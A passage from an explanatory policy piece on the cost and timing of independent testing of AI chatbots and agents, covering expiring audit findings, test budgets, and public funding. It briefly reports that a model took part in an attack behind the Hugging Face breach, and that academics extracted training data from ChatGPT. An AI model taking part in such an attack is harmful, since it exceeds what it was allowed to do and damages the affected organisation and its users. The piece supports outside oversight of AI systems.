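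Yearly audits have the same weakness. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audits to combine automatic monitoring with a deeper review after each major release, and findings to expire once the assumptions behind them are no longer true. Universities could similarly keep a set of questions and a calibrated grader ready, run the test when a new version appears, and post the dated failure rate while they prepare the full paper.

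Money is a bigger obstacle to testing some AI products than others. Suppose a chatbot conversation costs 10 cents and an agent needs $50 of computing to finish a task. The 300 or so tests needed to show that a failure rate is below 1% would cost $30 for the chatbot and $15,000 for the agent, and the team would have to pay again to test the next version. Academics have still done important work very cheaply, such as extracting training data from ChatGPT for $200.

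Investigating AI agents can cost far more. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 of API credits to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The incident was unusual, so the price may not be typical, but few university departments could pay it. OpenAI supplied the credits free, so the investigators depended on the company they were investigating. They also used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack, so it could have shared that model's faults.

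Universities can probably keep up with testing ordinary chatbots, where a good question matters more than a large budget. They are likely to fall behind on testing agents unless somebody other than the developers pays for the computing. A public fund could do this and require grant holders to publish their results.

Auditors could also make academic findings more useful. An auditor with access to a developer's records could pick 20 flaws that outsiders had reported, then check when the engineers saw each report, what they changed and what reason they recorded. This would often show whether a paper had prompted a fix. Illinois doesn't require audit reports to include this check, but an auditor could offer it without a new law.
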